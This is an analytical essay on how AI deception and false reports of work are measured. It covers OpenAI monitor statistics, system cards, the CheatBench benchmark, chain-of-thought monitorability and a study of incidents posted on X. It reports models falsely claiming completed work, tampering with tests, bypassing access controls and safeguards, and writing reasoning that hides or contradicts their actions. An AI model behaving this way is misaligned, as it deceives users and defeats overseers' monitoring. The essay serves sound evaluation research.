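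Precision describes only the responses a monitor flags, but AEI writes that the monitor correctly flags deceptive or harmful reasoning "81 percent of the time", which sounds like a claim about all the responses it reads. Mowshowitz reads the numbers correctly and does not much trust a 2.1% rate measured by a monitor with 81% precision. His doubt about the rate itself is reasonable, but a flawed monitor can still detect a large difference between two models if its flaws are similar for both.

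OpenAI also found one category in which GPT-5 was more deceptive than o3. GPT-5 sometimes decided not to cite sources when its instructions required them, though OpenAI notes that in many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite. Mowshowitz doubts that this is deception unless the model falsely claims that no sources exist. If he is right, GPT-5's 2.1% includes some behaviour that most people would not count as deception, and the improvement over o3 is somewhat larger than the difference between the two rates.

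### Correcting the two rates

The simplest correction multiplies each flagged rate by precision and divides by recall. It changes very little:

**o3: 4.8% × 0.81 / 0.84 = 4.6%**

**GPT-5: 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 = 2.0%**

The monitor's false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out. But the calculation assumes that the monitor had the same precision for both models, which is unlikely if one model deceives much less often than the other, because precision normally falls as the behaviour becomes rarer.

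Suppose instead that OpenAI measured the 81% on a sample in which deception was as common as in o3's responses. Out of 100,000 responses from o3, the monitor flags 4,800, of which 3,888 are deceptive and 912 are not. Those 3,888 are 84% of all deceptive responses, so there are 4,629 in total. The other 95,371 responses are not deceptive, so the false-positive rate is 912 / 95,371, or 0.96%.

If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same for GPT-5, the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives its prevalence:

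**(2.1% − 0.96%) / (84% − 0.96%) = 1.4%**

The table shows what each assumption implies for 100,000 responses.

| | o3 | GPT-5, same precision as o3 | GPT-5, same false-positive rate as o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,800 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Flagged and deceptive | 3,888 | 1,701 | 1,157 |
| Flagged but innocent | 912 | 399 | 943 |
| Deceptive but missed | 741 | 324 | 220 |
| All deceptive responses | 4,629 | 2,025 | 1,377 |
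| Precision | 81% | 81% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | 0.96% | 0.41% | 0.96% |

In the last column, nearly half of the flags on GPT-5's responses are false alarms, although the monitor is no worse at judging an individual response from GPT-5 than one from o3. Deception falls by 70% from o3 to GPT-5, but the raw flagged rate falls by only 56% because false alarms add almost the same amount to both models' rates.

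Keeping precision at 81% would require the false-positive rate to drop by more than half, which could happen if GPT-5's honest answers were easier to recognise as honest. The dispute over citations is evidence against such a drop, because flagging GPT-5 for omitting sources that do not exist is a new kind of false positive. Assuming a constant false-positive rate seems more natural than assuming constant precision, but neither assumption can replace a direct check of GPT-5's flags.

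*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines how misleading it can be to correct one model's results using a judge's error rates on another model. One of its measures of a judge is Youden's *J*, the judge's recall minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. Fiedler had language models grade two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions. On biology, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Applying the error rates from one model's answers to both models in that subject could make the more accurate model look worse with apparent statistical confidence.

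Any mismatch in error rates biases such a comparison in proportion to 1/*J*, so the same mismatch causes more bias when the judge is weak. OpenAI's monitor has a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 0.96%, which gives it a high *J* of 0.83. But because the behaviour is rare, a small mismatch can still change the estimate considerably. If the false-positive rate were half a percentage point higher for GPT-5 than for o3, the estimate of 1.4% would fall to 0.8%. If it were half a point lower, the estimate would rise to 2.0%.

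### The unknown mix of the validation set

The corrected figures above depend on a guess about how common deception was in OpenAI's validation data. Developers often include many more bad examples in such a set than ordinary traffic contains, because a random sample would have too few to measure recall.

Suppose that half of 1,000 validation conversations were deceptive. With 84% recall, the monitor would flag 420 of the 500 deceptive conversations. With 81% precision, it would also flag about 99 of the 500 honest ones, a false-positive rate of nearly 20%. At that rate, it would flag almost a fifth of ordinary traffic even if every response were honest. But OpenAI's monitor flagged only 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

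Putting that false-positive rate into the estimator gives a negative prevalence for both models. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), which discusses the same estimator for medical tests, points out that this happens whenever the flagged rate is below the false-positive rate, and that the result is meaningless as a prevalence. Smaller shares of deceptive conversations cause trouble too:

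| Deceptive share of validation set | Implied false-positive rate | Corrected rate for o3 | Corrected rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 4.6% | 0.96% | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | below zero |
| 50% | 19.7% | below zero | below zero |

The validation figures can describe GPT-5's traffic only if deceptive conversations made up less than about 10% of the validation set. The share may well have been higher in a set described as containing "deceptive and non-deceptive" conversations. In that case, the non-deceptive conversations were probably harder to classify than ordinary ones. Many of them might have closely resembled deception, while much of ChatGPT's traffic does not. The monitor's precision on real traffic could then be higher or lower than 81%.

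The two flagged rates still limit what the true rates could be. Suppose that recall is 84% for both models and that the monitor has the same false-positive rate for both. That false-positive rate cannot exceed 2.1%, or the monitor would have flagged more of GPT-5's responses than it did. If there are no false alarms, the true rates are 5.7% for o3 and 2.5% for GPT-5. If all of GPT-5's flags are false alarms, the true rates are 3.3% and zero. The gap between the models is therefore between 3.2 and 3.3 percentage points, so the flagged rates constrain the size of the improvement much more tightly than how often GPT-5 still deceived.

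A better validation sample would remove most of this uncertainty. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* recommends drawing it from the same traffic as the measurement, by the same random procedure. If some kinds of content are harder to judge than others, error rates from a set assembled for convenience can be wrong for the traffic as a whole.

### Missing images and impossible tasks

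OpenAI's announcement also includes a constructed test that showed a much larger improvement. The company removed all the images from the prompts of CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. An honest model should point out that there is no chart to read. According to OpenAI, o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

The rates in the test and in the production-like conversations differ so much partly because images rarely go missing in ordinary use. If all of o3's flagged deception had come from situations like the test, with the same 86.7% chance of a false answer, such situations would have made up about 5.5% of its responses (4.8 / 86.7). With the same share of such situations, GPT-5 would have had a flagged rate of about 0.5%, a quarter of what OpenAI measured. Much of the deception flagged in GPT-5's responses must therefore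 have come from situations where the model had improved less, or from false alarms.

The two results could fit together if the improvement was uneven. Suppose that some of the cases flagged in o3 became about 90% rarer, as the false answers about missing images did, and that the rest stayed as common as before. The first group would then have to make up about 63% of o3's flags for the overall rate to fall from 4.8% to 2.1%. The actual split was surely less neat, but the average improvement across real requests was clearly smaller than in the test.

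The training data may explain this. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to "fail gracefully" when it could not solve a task, including when the task was impossibly large or lacked something essential, and to cope better when its working environment failed. A question about a missing chart closely resembles these training tasks. Mowshowitz asks whether OpenAI was in effect training on the test, and whether the model would be as honest in situations unlike those in its training.

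His objection is strongest against the missing-image result and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was also less deceptive than o3 on impossible coding tasks. The production-like conversations are a better test of honesty in general, since nobody selected them for being impossible. Even there, the improvement could have come mainly from the minority of requests that resembled the training. OpenAI's announcement does not break down the 2.7-point fall by type of request, so readers can't tell whether it did.

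The results of constructed tests also depend on details that have no fixed counterpart in real use. In one test that Apollo Research, an outside organisation, ran on GPT-5 before its release, the model had an opportunity to falsify a log. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports a deception rate of 3.4% when the instructions simply gave the model a goal, and 21% when they stressed that nothing else mattered. The model's awareness of being tested also makes the rates harder to interpret. According to AEI's summary of the system card, GPT-5 was more prone to deception when it did not remark on being evaluated.

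### What the fall from o3 to GPT-5 supports

The difference between 4.8% and 2.1% is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI says only that the set of conversations was large, but even with only 1,000 independent responses from each model, the margin of error on the 2.7-point difference would be about 1.6 points.

A drop in the monitor's recall is a more serious possibility. OpenAI's own training experiment had shown that an agent can go on cheating while its reasoning reveals less of it. If GPT-5 was as deceptive as o3, at 4.6%, and the false-positive rate stayed at 0.96%, the monitor's recall would have had to fall from 84% for o3 to about 26% for GPT-5 to produce a flagged rate of 2.1%. The training experiment showed that a fall that large is possible, but the agent in that experiment had been penalised directly for what it wrote in its reasoning. A moderate loss of recall would make the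 improvement smaller without removing it. If recall fell to 60%, for example, GPT-5's true rate would be 1.9% instead of 1.4%.

The evidence therefore suggests that GPT-5's reasoning responses contained substantially less deception visible in the chain of thought than o3's did on similar conversations. The raw reduction of 56% is a reasonable estimate, and the true reduction is probably larger if the monitor had the same error rates for both models. GPT-5's actual rate of deception is much less certain, since plausible assumptions put it anywhere from near zero to 2.5%, or higher if the monitor's recall was below 84%.

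OpenAI's 2.1% total combines false claims about completed tasks with other behaviour, such as the missing citations, and OpenAI does not give the share of each. Readers therefore cannot tell from this figure how often GPT-5 misrepresented its work, for example by claiming to have run a check that it had not run.

OpenAI could have narrowed the range considerably by checking random samples of each model's responses by hand. Reviewing 200 flagged responses per model would have been enough to estimate precision to within about seven percentage points. Estimating recall takes far more work because missed cases are rare. On the figures in the table above, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged responses would contain about eight deceptive ones for o3 and only two or three for GPT-5. As models deceive less often, a developer has to read many more honest answers to find each missed case and show that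 its monitor still works.

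## System-card rates after GPT-5

In its system cards from March to September 2026, OpenAI measured false reports of work in regenerated ChatGPT conversations, on coding tasks meant to draw out dishonesty, in tests with a broken search tool, and in replays of its employees' coding sessions. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, wherever OpenAI compared their false reports. But these results do not continue the series that ended with GPT-5's 2.1%. The most realistic result also depends on a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning, which OpenAI has found reveals less than Sol's did.

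### Difficult and representative prompts in the GPT-5.4 card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) includes tests on "challenging prompts" that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI warns, as it did for GPT-5.2, that error rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". The tests cover disallowed content such as harassment, so the warning doesn't apply to the card's estimates of deception.

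Those estimates come from a pilot of deployment simulation, in which OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking write new answers in conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.2 Thinking traffic, then labelled the answers automatically. Using the same procedure, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's answers would comply with its harassment policy, which means about one in 2,100 would not. It presents the deception estimates in a chart and gives no percentages in the text.

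OpenAI had also widened its list of deceptive behaviours since GPT-5. It added asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, after its researchers found both in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Any total that includes them is not comparable with GPT-5's 2.1%. OpenAI uses the estimates mainly to catch large regressions before release, and claims only that the method has predicted whether a rate would rise very significantly. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on production-like traffic.

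### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models misrepresented their work on coding tasks. OpenAI counted the final responses that contained misleading claims, including false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification or continuing background work. At maximum reasoning effort (the setting that lets a model think longest), GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. OpenAI also tested the models on tasks that would normally require a web search while the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to acknowledge that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra.

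These ratios do not show how common the behaviour is, since a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.1% are both fourfold. OpenAI plots the underlying rates for the coding test but does not expect them to match production, because it selected the tasks to elicit dishonesty. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products include to discourage such deception. People who use Astra through ChatGPT or Codex should therefore see fewer false claims than the tests suggest.

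Apollo Research, which had also tested GPT-5, contributed a test in which a model could falsify data labels during a simulated research task. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 36 of 100. Apollo draws few conclusions from Astra's low rate because the testing period was short and, at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples.

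On 22 September, OpenAI added results for two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The table lists the measurements from March to September.

| Model and date | Behaviour | Result | Unit and population | Monitor | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, 5 March | Several kinds of deception | Chart by category | Final answers in conversations resembling GPT-5.2 traffic | Automatic labelling | Simulated ordinary traffic |
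| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Misleading claims about coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 4 times Astra's | Final responses on selected coding tasks | Not stated | Deliberately difficult tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Not admitting that search is unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 10 times Astra's | Final messages on tasks that need search | Not stated | Constructed test |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Falsifying data labels | 0.17%, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs of one simulated research task | Not stated | Constructed test by Apollo |
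| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Any misalignment of low severity | 13.62%, against 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol | 54,218 internal Codex tasks | Language model judging the chain of thought | Simulated ordinary traffic |
| GPT-6 Sol, 22 September | Misleading claims about coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is nearly 8 times GPT-6 Sol's | Final responses, updated test | Not stated | Deliberately difficult tasks |
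| GPT-6 Sol, 22 September | Not admitting that search is unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is nearly 16 times GPT-6 Sol's | Final messages, updated test | Not stated | Constructed test |
| GPT-6 Sol, 22 September | Any misalignment of low severity | 14.80%, against 19.67% for GPT-5.6 Sol | 50,319 internal Codex tasks | Language model judging the chain of thought | Simulated ordinary traffic |

GPT-6 Luna, compared with GPT-5.6 Luna, improved by a factor of about three in both the coding test and the search test.

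The simulated Codex tasks come closest to ordinary use. OpenAI applied deployment simulation to past tasks its employees had given Codex, using both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to write the final turn. A language model simulated the tools' responses. The monitor then assigned each turn one of eleven misalignment categories and a severity from 0 to 4.

OpenAI most prominently reports the flags at severity 3 and above, of which Astra received 34 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it provides little evidence about false reports. In the four examples OpenAI published, Astra extracted a credential, weakened a deployment safeguard, bypassed access controls, and gave an automated helper more permissions than it needed. OpenAI says misaligned behaviour such as overclaiming success is most often low severity.

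The relevant flags are therefore mostly among those at severity 1 or 2, which fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. Deception was one of the categories that became rarer, but OpenAI doesn't give its share in the text, so the monitor could have flagged Astra for low-severity deception in up to 13.62% of tasks. OpenAI also cautions that the simulation is a better guide to risk inside the company than to use outside it.

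### Whether the rates form a trend

Only the two Codex simulations come close to repeating a measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol's low-severity flagged rate was almost the same in both, at 19.46% and 19.67%, so it is reasonable to compare Astra's 13.62% with GPT-6 Sol's 14.80%. But OpenAI published these two results within three weeks of each other, and they cover models of the same generation, so they cannot show how rates have changed since GPT-5.

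Comparisons across the other rows are much less reliable. Even a modest revision can change a test's results, as another of OpenAI's September tests suggests. That test measures how often a model tries to get around a safety check that has refused a command. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs in the original version and 7.3% in the 22 September version.

The same percentage can refer to different things. The flagged rate for o1 on synthetic chat prompts was 0.17%, and by coincidence Astra falsified labels in the same share of runs in Apollo's single research scenario.

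Comparisons between two models in the same test are more reliable, though the choice of tasks can favour the newer one. If a developer collects tasks on which its old model failed, a new model that fails just as often, but on different tasks, will look better. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.6 Sol's failures guided its choice of coding tasks, so some of the fourfold difference could come from selection. Selection is less likely to explain the tenfold difference with the broken search tool, because that test uses a simple fault rather than a collection of old failures.

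The comparisons are decent evidence that OpenAI's 2026 models make fewer false reports than their immediate predecessors in the situations OpenAI tests. They do not show that false reports in ordinary use have declined steadily since GPT-5, because OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and used different traffic from the traffic that produced the 2.1% figure.

A falling rate of false claims also does not necessarily make a model's reports more useful. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned, among other things, to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. An agent that adds disclaimers to everything makes few false claims, but its user still has to check all the work.

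### CheatBench and planted opportunities

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *CheatBench* in September 2026. The benchmark compares models from seven developers, including Anthropic and Google, by placing agents in situations where they can cheat and counting how often they try.

In one environment, the agent must work out where a photograph was taken, as a player in a geography tournament would. The image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Trying to read or use the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails, but noticing the pointer does not. In other environments, an agent whose manager is assessing its ability has access to a colleague's protein designs, or an agent preparing a report for a client has access to a competitor's finished report.

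The overall rates range from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The table shows how much the rates vary by type of work, and its last column gives the average across all ten of the benchmark's categories.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Protein design | Client work | Software engineering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
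| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 70% | 55% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 100% | 40% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 55% | 15% | 78% |

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports each model's overall rate as its "cheat probability" and asks whether businesses should consider these rates when choosing a model. The benchmark's designers planted an opportunity to cheat in each agent environment, and the benchmark does not measure how often real jobs offer one. The rates are therefore not the probability that a model will cheat on a company's work.

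The average also gives every category equal weight, regardless of its share of real use. Astra's CheatBench rate was 0% for software engineering and 100% for the benchmark's tedious calculations, so the rate a user would see depends on which tasks they give it. One of the ten categories, sycophancy, is scored by how far a model's probability estimates move towards the user's opinion or interests, rather than as a share of attempts.

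Small changes in the setting also matter. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developers' harnesses (the software through which a model uses its tools) with a general one, the average for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence so that the agent had to show its ability against other players instead of beating the best chess algorithms. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work could also reduce cheating substantially, although Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with the reminder.

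CheatBench also counts cheating that the agent openly admits, which is not misrepresentation of work. This helps explain why GPT-6 Sol scored 72% on CheatBench even though OpenAI's coding test showed a nearly eightfold improvement over its predecessor. The two results agree better on coding, since GPT-6 Sol never cheated in CheatBench's software engineering category.

CheatBench also compares older and newer models, and its results contrast with the improvement in OpenAI's cards. On matched examples from four types of task, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer models found more of the planted clues and acted on a larger share of those they found.

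A low score is also limited evidence. Phan and colleagues point out that it shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

### Whether the reasoning still reveals the behaviour

CheatBench can often detect cheating from an agent's actions, because its designers know which file the agent should not open. OpenAI's monitor for the Codex simulation judged the models' chains of thought, so the rates at which it flagged misbehaviour depend on how much evidence of it the models wrote there.

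In December 2025 the evidence on monitorability was fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", and found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability. Monitorability was generally low when the reasoning was short and generally higher when it was longer.

In one of the paper's examples, a model was given a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly. It tampered with the tests and told the user that it had implemented the fix. The model did not mention doing anything wrong in its reasoning.

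Results for later OpenAI models were mixed at first. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored somewhat below GPT-5 Thinking and slightly above GPT-5.2 Thinking. It did better than GPT-5 on impossible tasks. OpenAI attributed much of its decline in two groups of tests to mismatches between the monitor and the graders that supplied the correct labels.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger gap in 2026. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models tried to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system, under rules about which systems they could attack. A monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and every model tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed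 cases.

The models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought, though this finding excludes GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because AISI lacked full access to their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it reasons before an action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood the rules.

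A model's written reasoning can also contradict what it does next. In a CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had failed seven times to design an acceptable protein and had found a colleague's designs. According to the recorded summary of its reasoning, it concluded that it should not look at them and would work independently. Its next action was to open the file containing the designs. Someone who read only the reasoning would have classed the run as honest.

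In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, but the system card also reports lower scores in tests without that instruction. At most lengths of reasoning, Astra scored below Sol both when the monitor read only the chain of thought and when it also read the actions. When the monitor read only the chain of thought, the gap narrowed as Astra reasoned for longer. Astra scored higher than Sol only when the monitor had no access to the reasoning.

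An invented example that includes false alarms shows how such a decline can affect a published rate. A developer simulates 100,000 tasks with an older and a newer model, and each model misreports its work in 3,000 of them. The monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of honest reports from both models, but it catches a smaller share of the newer model's false reports.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
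| False reports | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False reports flagged | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Honest reports flagged | 485 | 485 |
| Flagged rate | 2.9% | 2.0% |

The flagged rate falls by 31% although prevalence stays at 3%. Someone who checked the flags by hand would find that 83% were correct for the older model and 76% for the newer one. The monitor's false-positive rate has not changed, so the lower share of correct flags does not mean that the monitor has become more prone to false alarms.

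Astra's low-severity flags in the Codex simulation fell by almost the same proportion, 30%. Leaving false alarms aside, a drop in recall from 80% to 56% would produce that fall without any change in behaviour. OpenAI does not report this monitor's recall on either model's Codex tasks, so it is unclear how much of the fall reflects a change in behaviour. The fall in severe flags is harder to explain by lower recall. Recall would have had to drop by more than half, and OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating even without the model's reasoning.

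The result with the broken search tool depends much less on Astra's reasoning. OpenAI knew the tool was unavailable, so it needed only the final message to check whether the model had admitted this. Astra's tenfold improvement is good evidence that it reports this failure more honestly, but weaker evidence about false claims in long coding sessions, where nobody has arranged the fault and a monitor has to discover what went wrong.

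## Cases reported by users and companies

Users run into situations that developers didn't think to test, and some of them publish what happened. In March 2026 a British research organisation compiled hundreds of these cases and found that their number had risen nearly fivefold in five months. This count can't show whether misrepresentation became more common, because it also depends on how many people use the models, notice a problem and post about it.

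### Early accounts of o3 and Claude

In April 2025 Transluce, the organisation behind Zhang's later study of coding agents, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. Transluce's researchers gave an early version of OpenAI's o3 tasks that required running code, but no tool to run it. When a tester asked for a random prime number, the model supplied a number and claimed to have checked it with a program. When the tester pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying mistake instead of admitting that it had not run a program. In other conversations it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

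The testers were looking for false claims and had created the opportunity for this one, so the conversations are close to a constructed test. The conversations drew attention to a kind of misrepresentation similar to the one Williams and colleagues later counted as "lying about tools".

Greenblatt's 2026 account for Redwood Research is based on large jobs he wanted done. In one, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one operation while others continue. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it had not.

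Another model ran a script to set up new machines. The script printed errors showing it had failed, but the model said only that the task was done. It acknowledged the failure after Greenblatt found that the machines did not work and asked about it. In both cases, the false impression came mainly from what the model left out, and a direct question was enough to correct it, but a user who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to ask.

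Greenblatt also tried to stop models from quitting early by requiring them to state that they had finished the task and gone through a checklist. They sometimes stated this when it was untrue, which he describes as clearly a lie. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, though he isn't sure how far this applies elsewhere.

His observations about reviewers matter more for measurement. Models he asked to check other models' work sometimes accepted misleading write-ups, even when he told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. A monitor that relies on an agent's own account of its work could make the same mistake.

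### How one study counted incidents on X

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, tried to collect cases systematically in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched the social network X for posts published between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, such as "fabricate" or "yikes", and include either an image or a link to a shared chat. They wanted transcripts so that others could see what the model wrote.

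| Stage | What it kept | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Posts matching the search terms | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening by a cheap language model | Anything that might describe misbehaviour, with doubtful cases kept | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring by Claude Opus 4.6 | Posts scoring at least 5 out of 9 for strength of evidence | 895 posts |
| Merging of duplicates | Separate incidents | 698 incidents |

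Shaffer Shane and colleagues study scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. An agent that openly deletes the wrong files can therefore count, although it has misrepresented nothing. However, Opus 4.6, which scored the incidents, was instructed to discount ordinary errors and hallucinations unless there was evidence that a false statement served some goal. This excludes many of the honest errors that count as misrepresentation of work. The 698 incidents are thus a mixture, and the study doesn't give the number that involved false reports.

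It reports that the most common deceptions concerned "fake activities". In one post, Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved files to disk when they existed only in its context window, the text it can currently work from. The user twice asked it to verify this, and both times it confirmed that the files were saved. The data disappeared when the software condensed the conversation to make room. In another post, a model presented the results of trading tests on a user's data without having run the tests. For months, xAI's Grok told a user about review queues, ticket numbers and human teams handling the user's suggested edits. None of these queues, ticket numbers or teams existed or were accessible to Grok.

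Several of the reports include an admission by the model. The model that invented trading results wrote that it had wanted "to sound authoritative", and another wrote that it had faked a repair so that the user would stop being angry. A model's admission that it ran no tests may be easy to confirm from the logs, but its stated motive is much weaker evidence of why it acted that way. Greenblatt suspects that Opus 4.5's explanations of its own behaviour are little more informative than another model's reading of the same transcript.

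**Reliability of the scores.** Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum for inclusion. A score of 5 means scheming-related behaviour is more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the report's credibility is in some doubt. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more. A threshold of 6 would have reduced the total to 182.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.70. This is a respectable result, but the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. The test was far too small to rule out that Opus 4.6 wrongly gave a qualifying score to one in 500 irrelevant posts, which would account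 for about 365 of the 895.

**Duplicates.** One incident, in which an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw deleted a user's emails, appeared in 112 of the 895 posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues first grouped posts with similar descriptions, then merged groups that involved the same product and kind of action within 60 days. They inspected every group of three or more posts by hand and found, for example, that six posts about Claude deleting data described six unrelated events.

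Some duplicates seem to remain. The study counts five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although it describes one as a later report of a database deletion and another as a follow-up to a codebase wipe, both already on the list. A few such errors make little difference to a total of 698.

### What rose nearly fivefold

The study found 65 incidents in its first 32 days (about 2 a day) and 319 in its last 32 (about 10 a day), a 4.9-fold increase. Statistical tests all but rule out random fluctuation, but they can't show what caused the increase.

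Credible incidents grew faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour on X. To check whether the increase in incidents only reflected more discussion, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared it with two other series from X. Posts that passed the first screening, most of which contained no credible incident, rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450. Posts that mentioned AI together with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The share of screened posts that contained credible incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.61%.

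The researchers also fitted a regression to the daily counts. Incidents grew by about 47% a month before adjustment, and by about 27% a month after adjusting for the daily volume of both kinds of post. More discussion therefore explains a good part of the rise, but on this model incidents would still have increased about 2.6-fold over four months.

The comparison also makes it unlikely that scoring errors caused the increase. If Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted a constant share of irrelevant posts, its false alarms would have grown only 1.7-fold, the same as the number of posts it read.

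Neither series measures how much people used the models, and the study has no count of sessions. This gap is especially serious for these five months because OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and new coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed. People who had been asking a chatbot questions could now let an agent manage their inbox or change their files. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents could explain the increase, as could changes in reporting. They say their method can't reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme.

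Some coverage was less careful, such as OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents whose title presents a rise in reported incidents as a rise in disobedience. In a column for Sify, Bordoloi objects that the study relies more on its language than on its data, though he grants that there is some truth in the findings. His objection is fair for the word "scheming", since the researchers themselves find it difficult to establish scheming conclusively in any single incident. It applies less to the examples of false reports, because a model that claims to have saved a file it never saved has misrepresented its work whatever its motive.

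### From a session to a counted incident

An incident can enter a count like this only after a user has noticed it and posted about it, and the search has found the post. The expected number of incidents is a product:

**incidents found = sessions × prevalence × chance the user notices × chance of posting × chance the search finds the post**

Prevalence here is per session, and the last factor includes the chance that the post scores high enough to count. The figures in this example are invented, except for the 65 incidents in the first month, which match the study's count.

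| | First month | Final month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 20 million | 2× |
| Prevalence | 1% | 1% | None |
| Sessions with the behaviour | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2× |
| Chance the user notices | 10% | 15% | 1.5× |
| Chance of posting | 1.3% | 2.17% | 1.67× |
| Chance the search finds the post | 50% | 50% | None |
| Incidents found | 65 | About 326 | 5× |

Three moderate changes could together raise the number of reported cases fivefold (2 × 1.5 × 1.67 ≈ 5), even if models misbehave in the same share of sessions. Use could double after a popular new agent comes out. Users could become 1.5 times as likely to notice misbehavior after reading about other people's deleted inboxes, and 1.67 times as likely to post about it once such stories attract attention.

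The study's adjustment for discussion does not remove this possibility. Even if the 1.7-fold growth in screened posts captures the whole change in people's willingness to post, dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a factor of about 2.9. A doubling of use and a 1.5-fold increase in the share of cases people notice would account for that.

Under the same formula, prevalence could double without changing the count if models became more convincing and users noticed problems half as often. If use grew tenfold and incidents rose fivefold, prevalence would have halved, all else being equal. Finding out which of these happened requires usage figures, which are held mostly by AI companies. It also requires an estimate of how often users notice a false report, which usage data alone can't provide.

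### Striking cases and unnoticed ones

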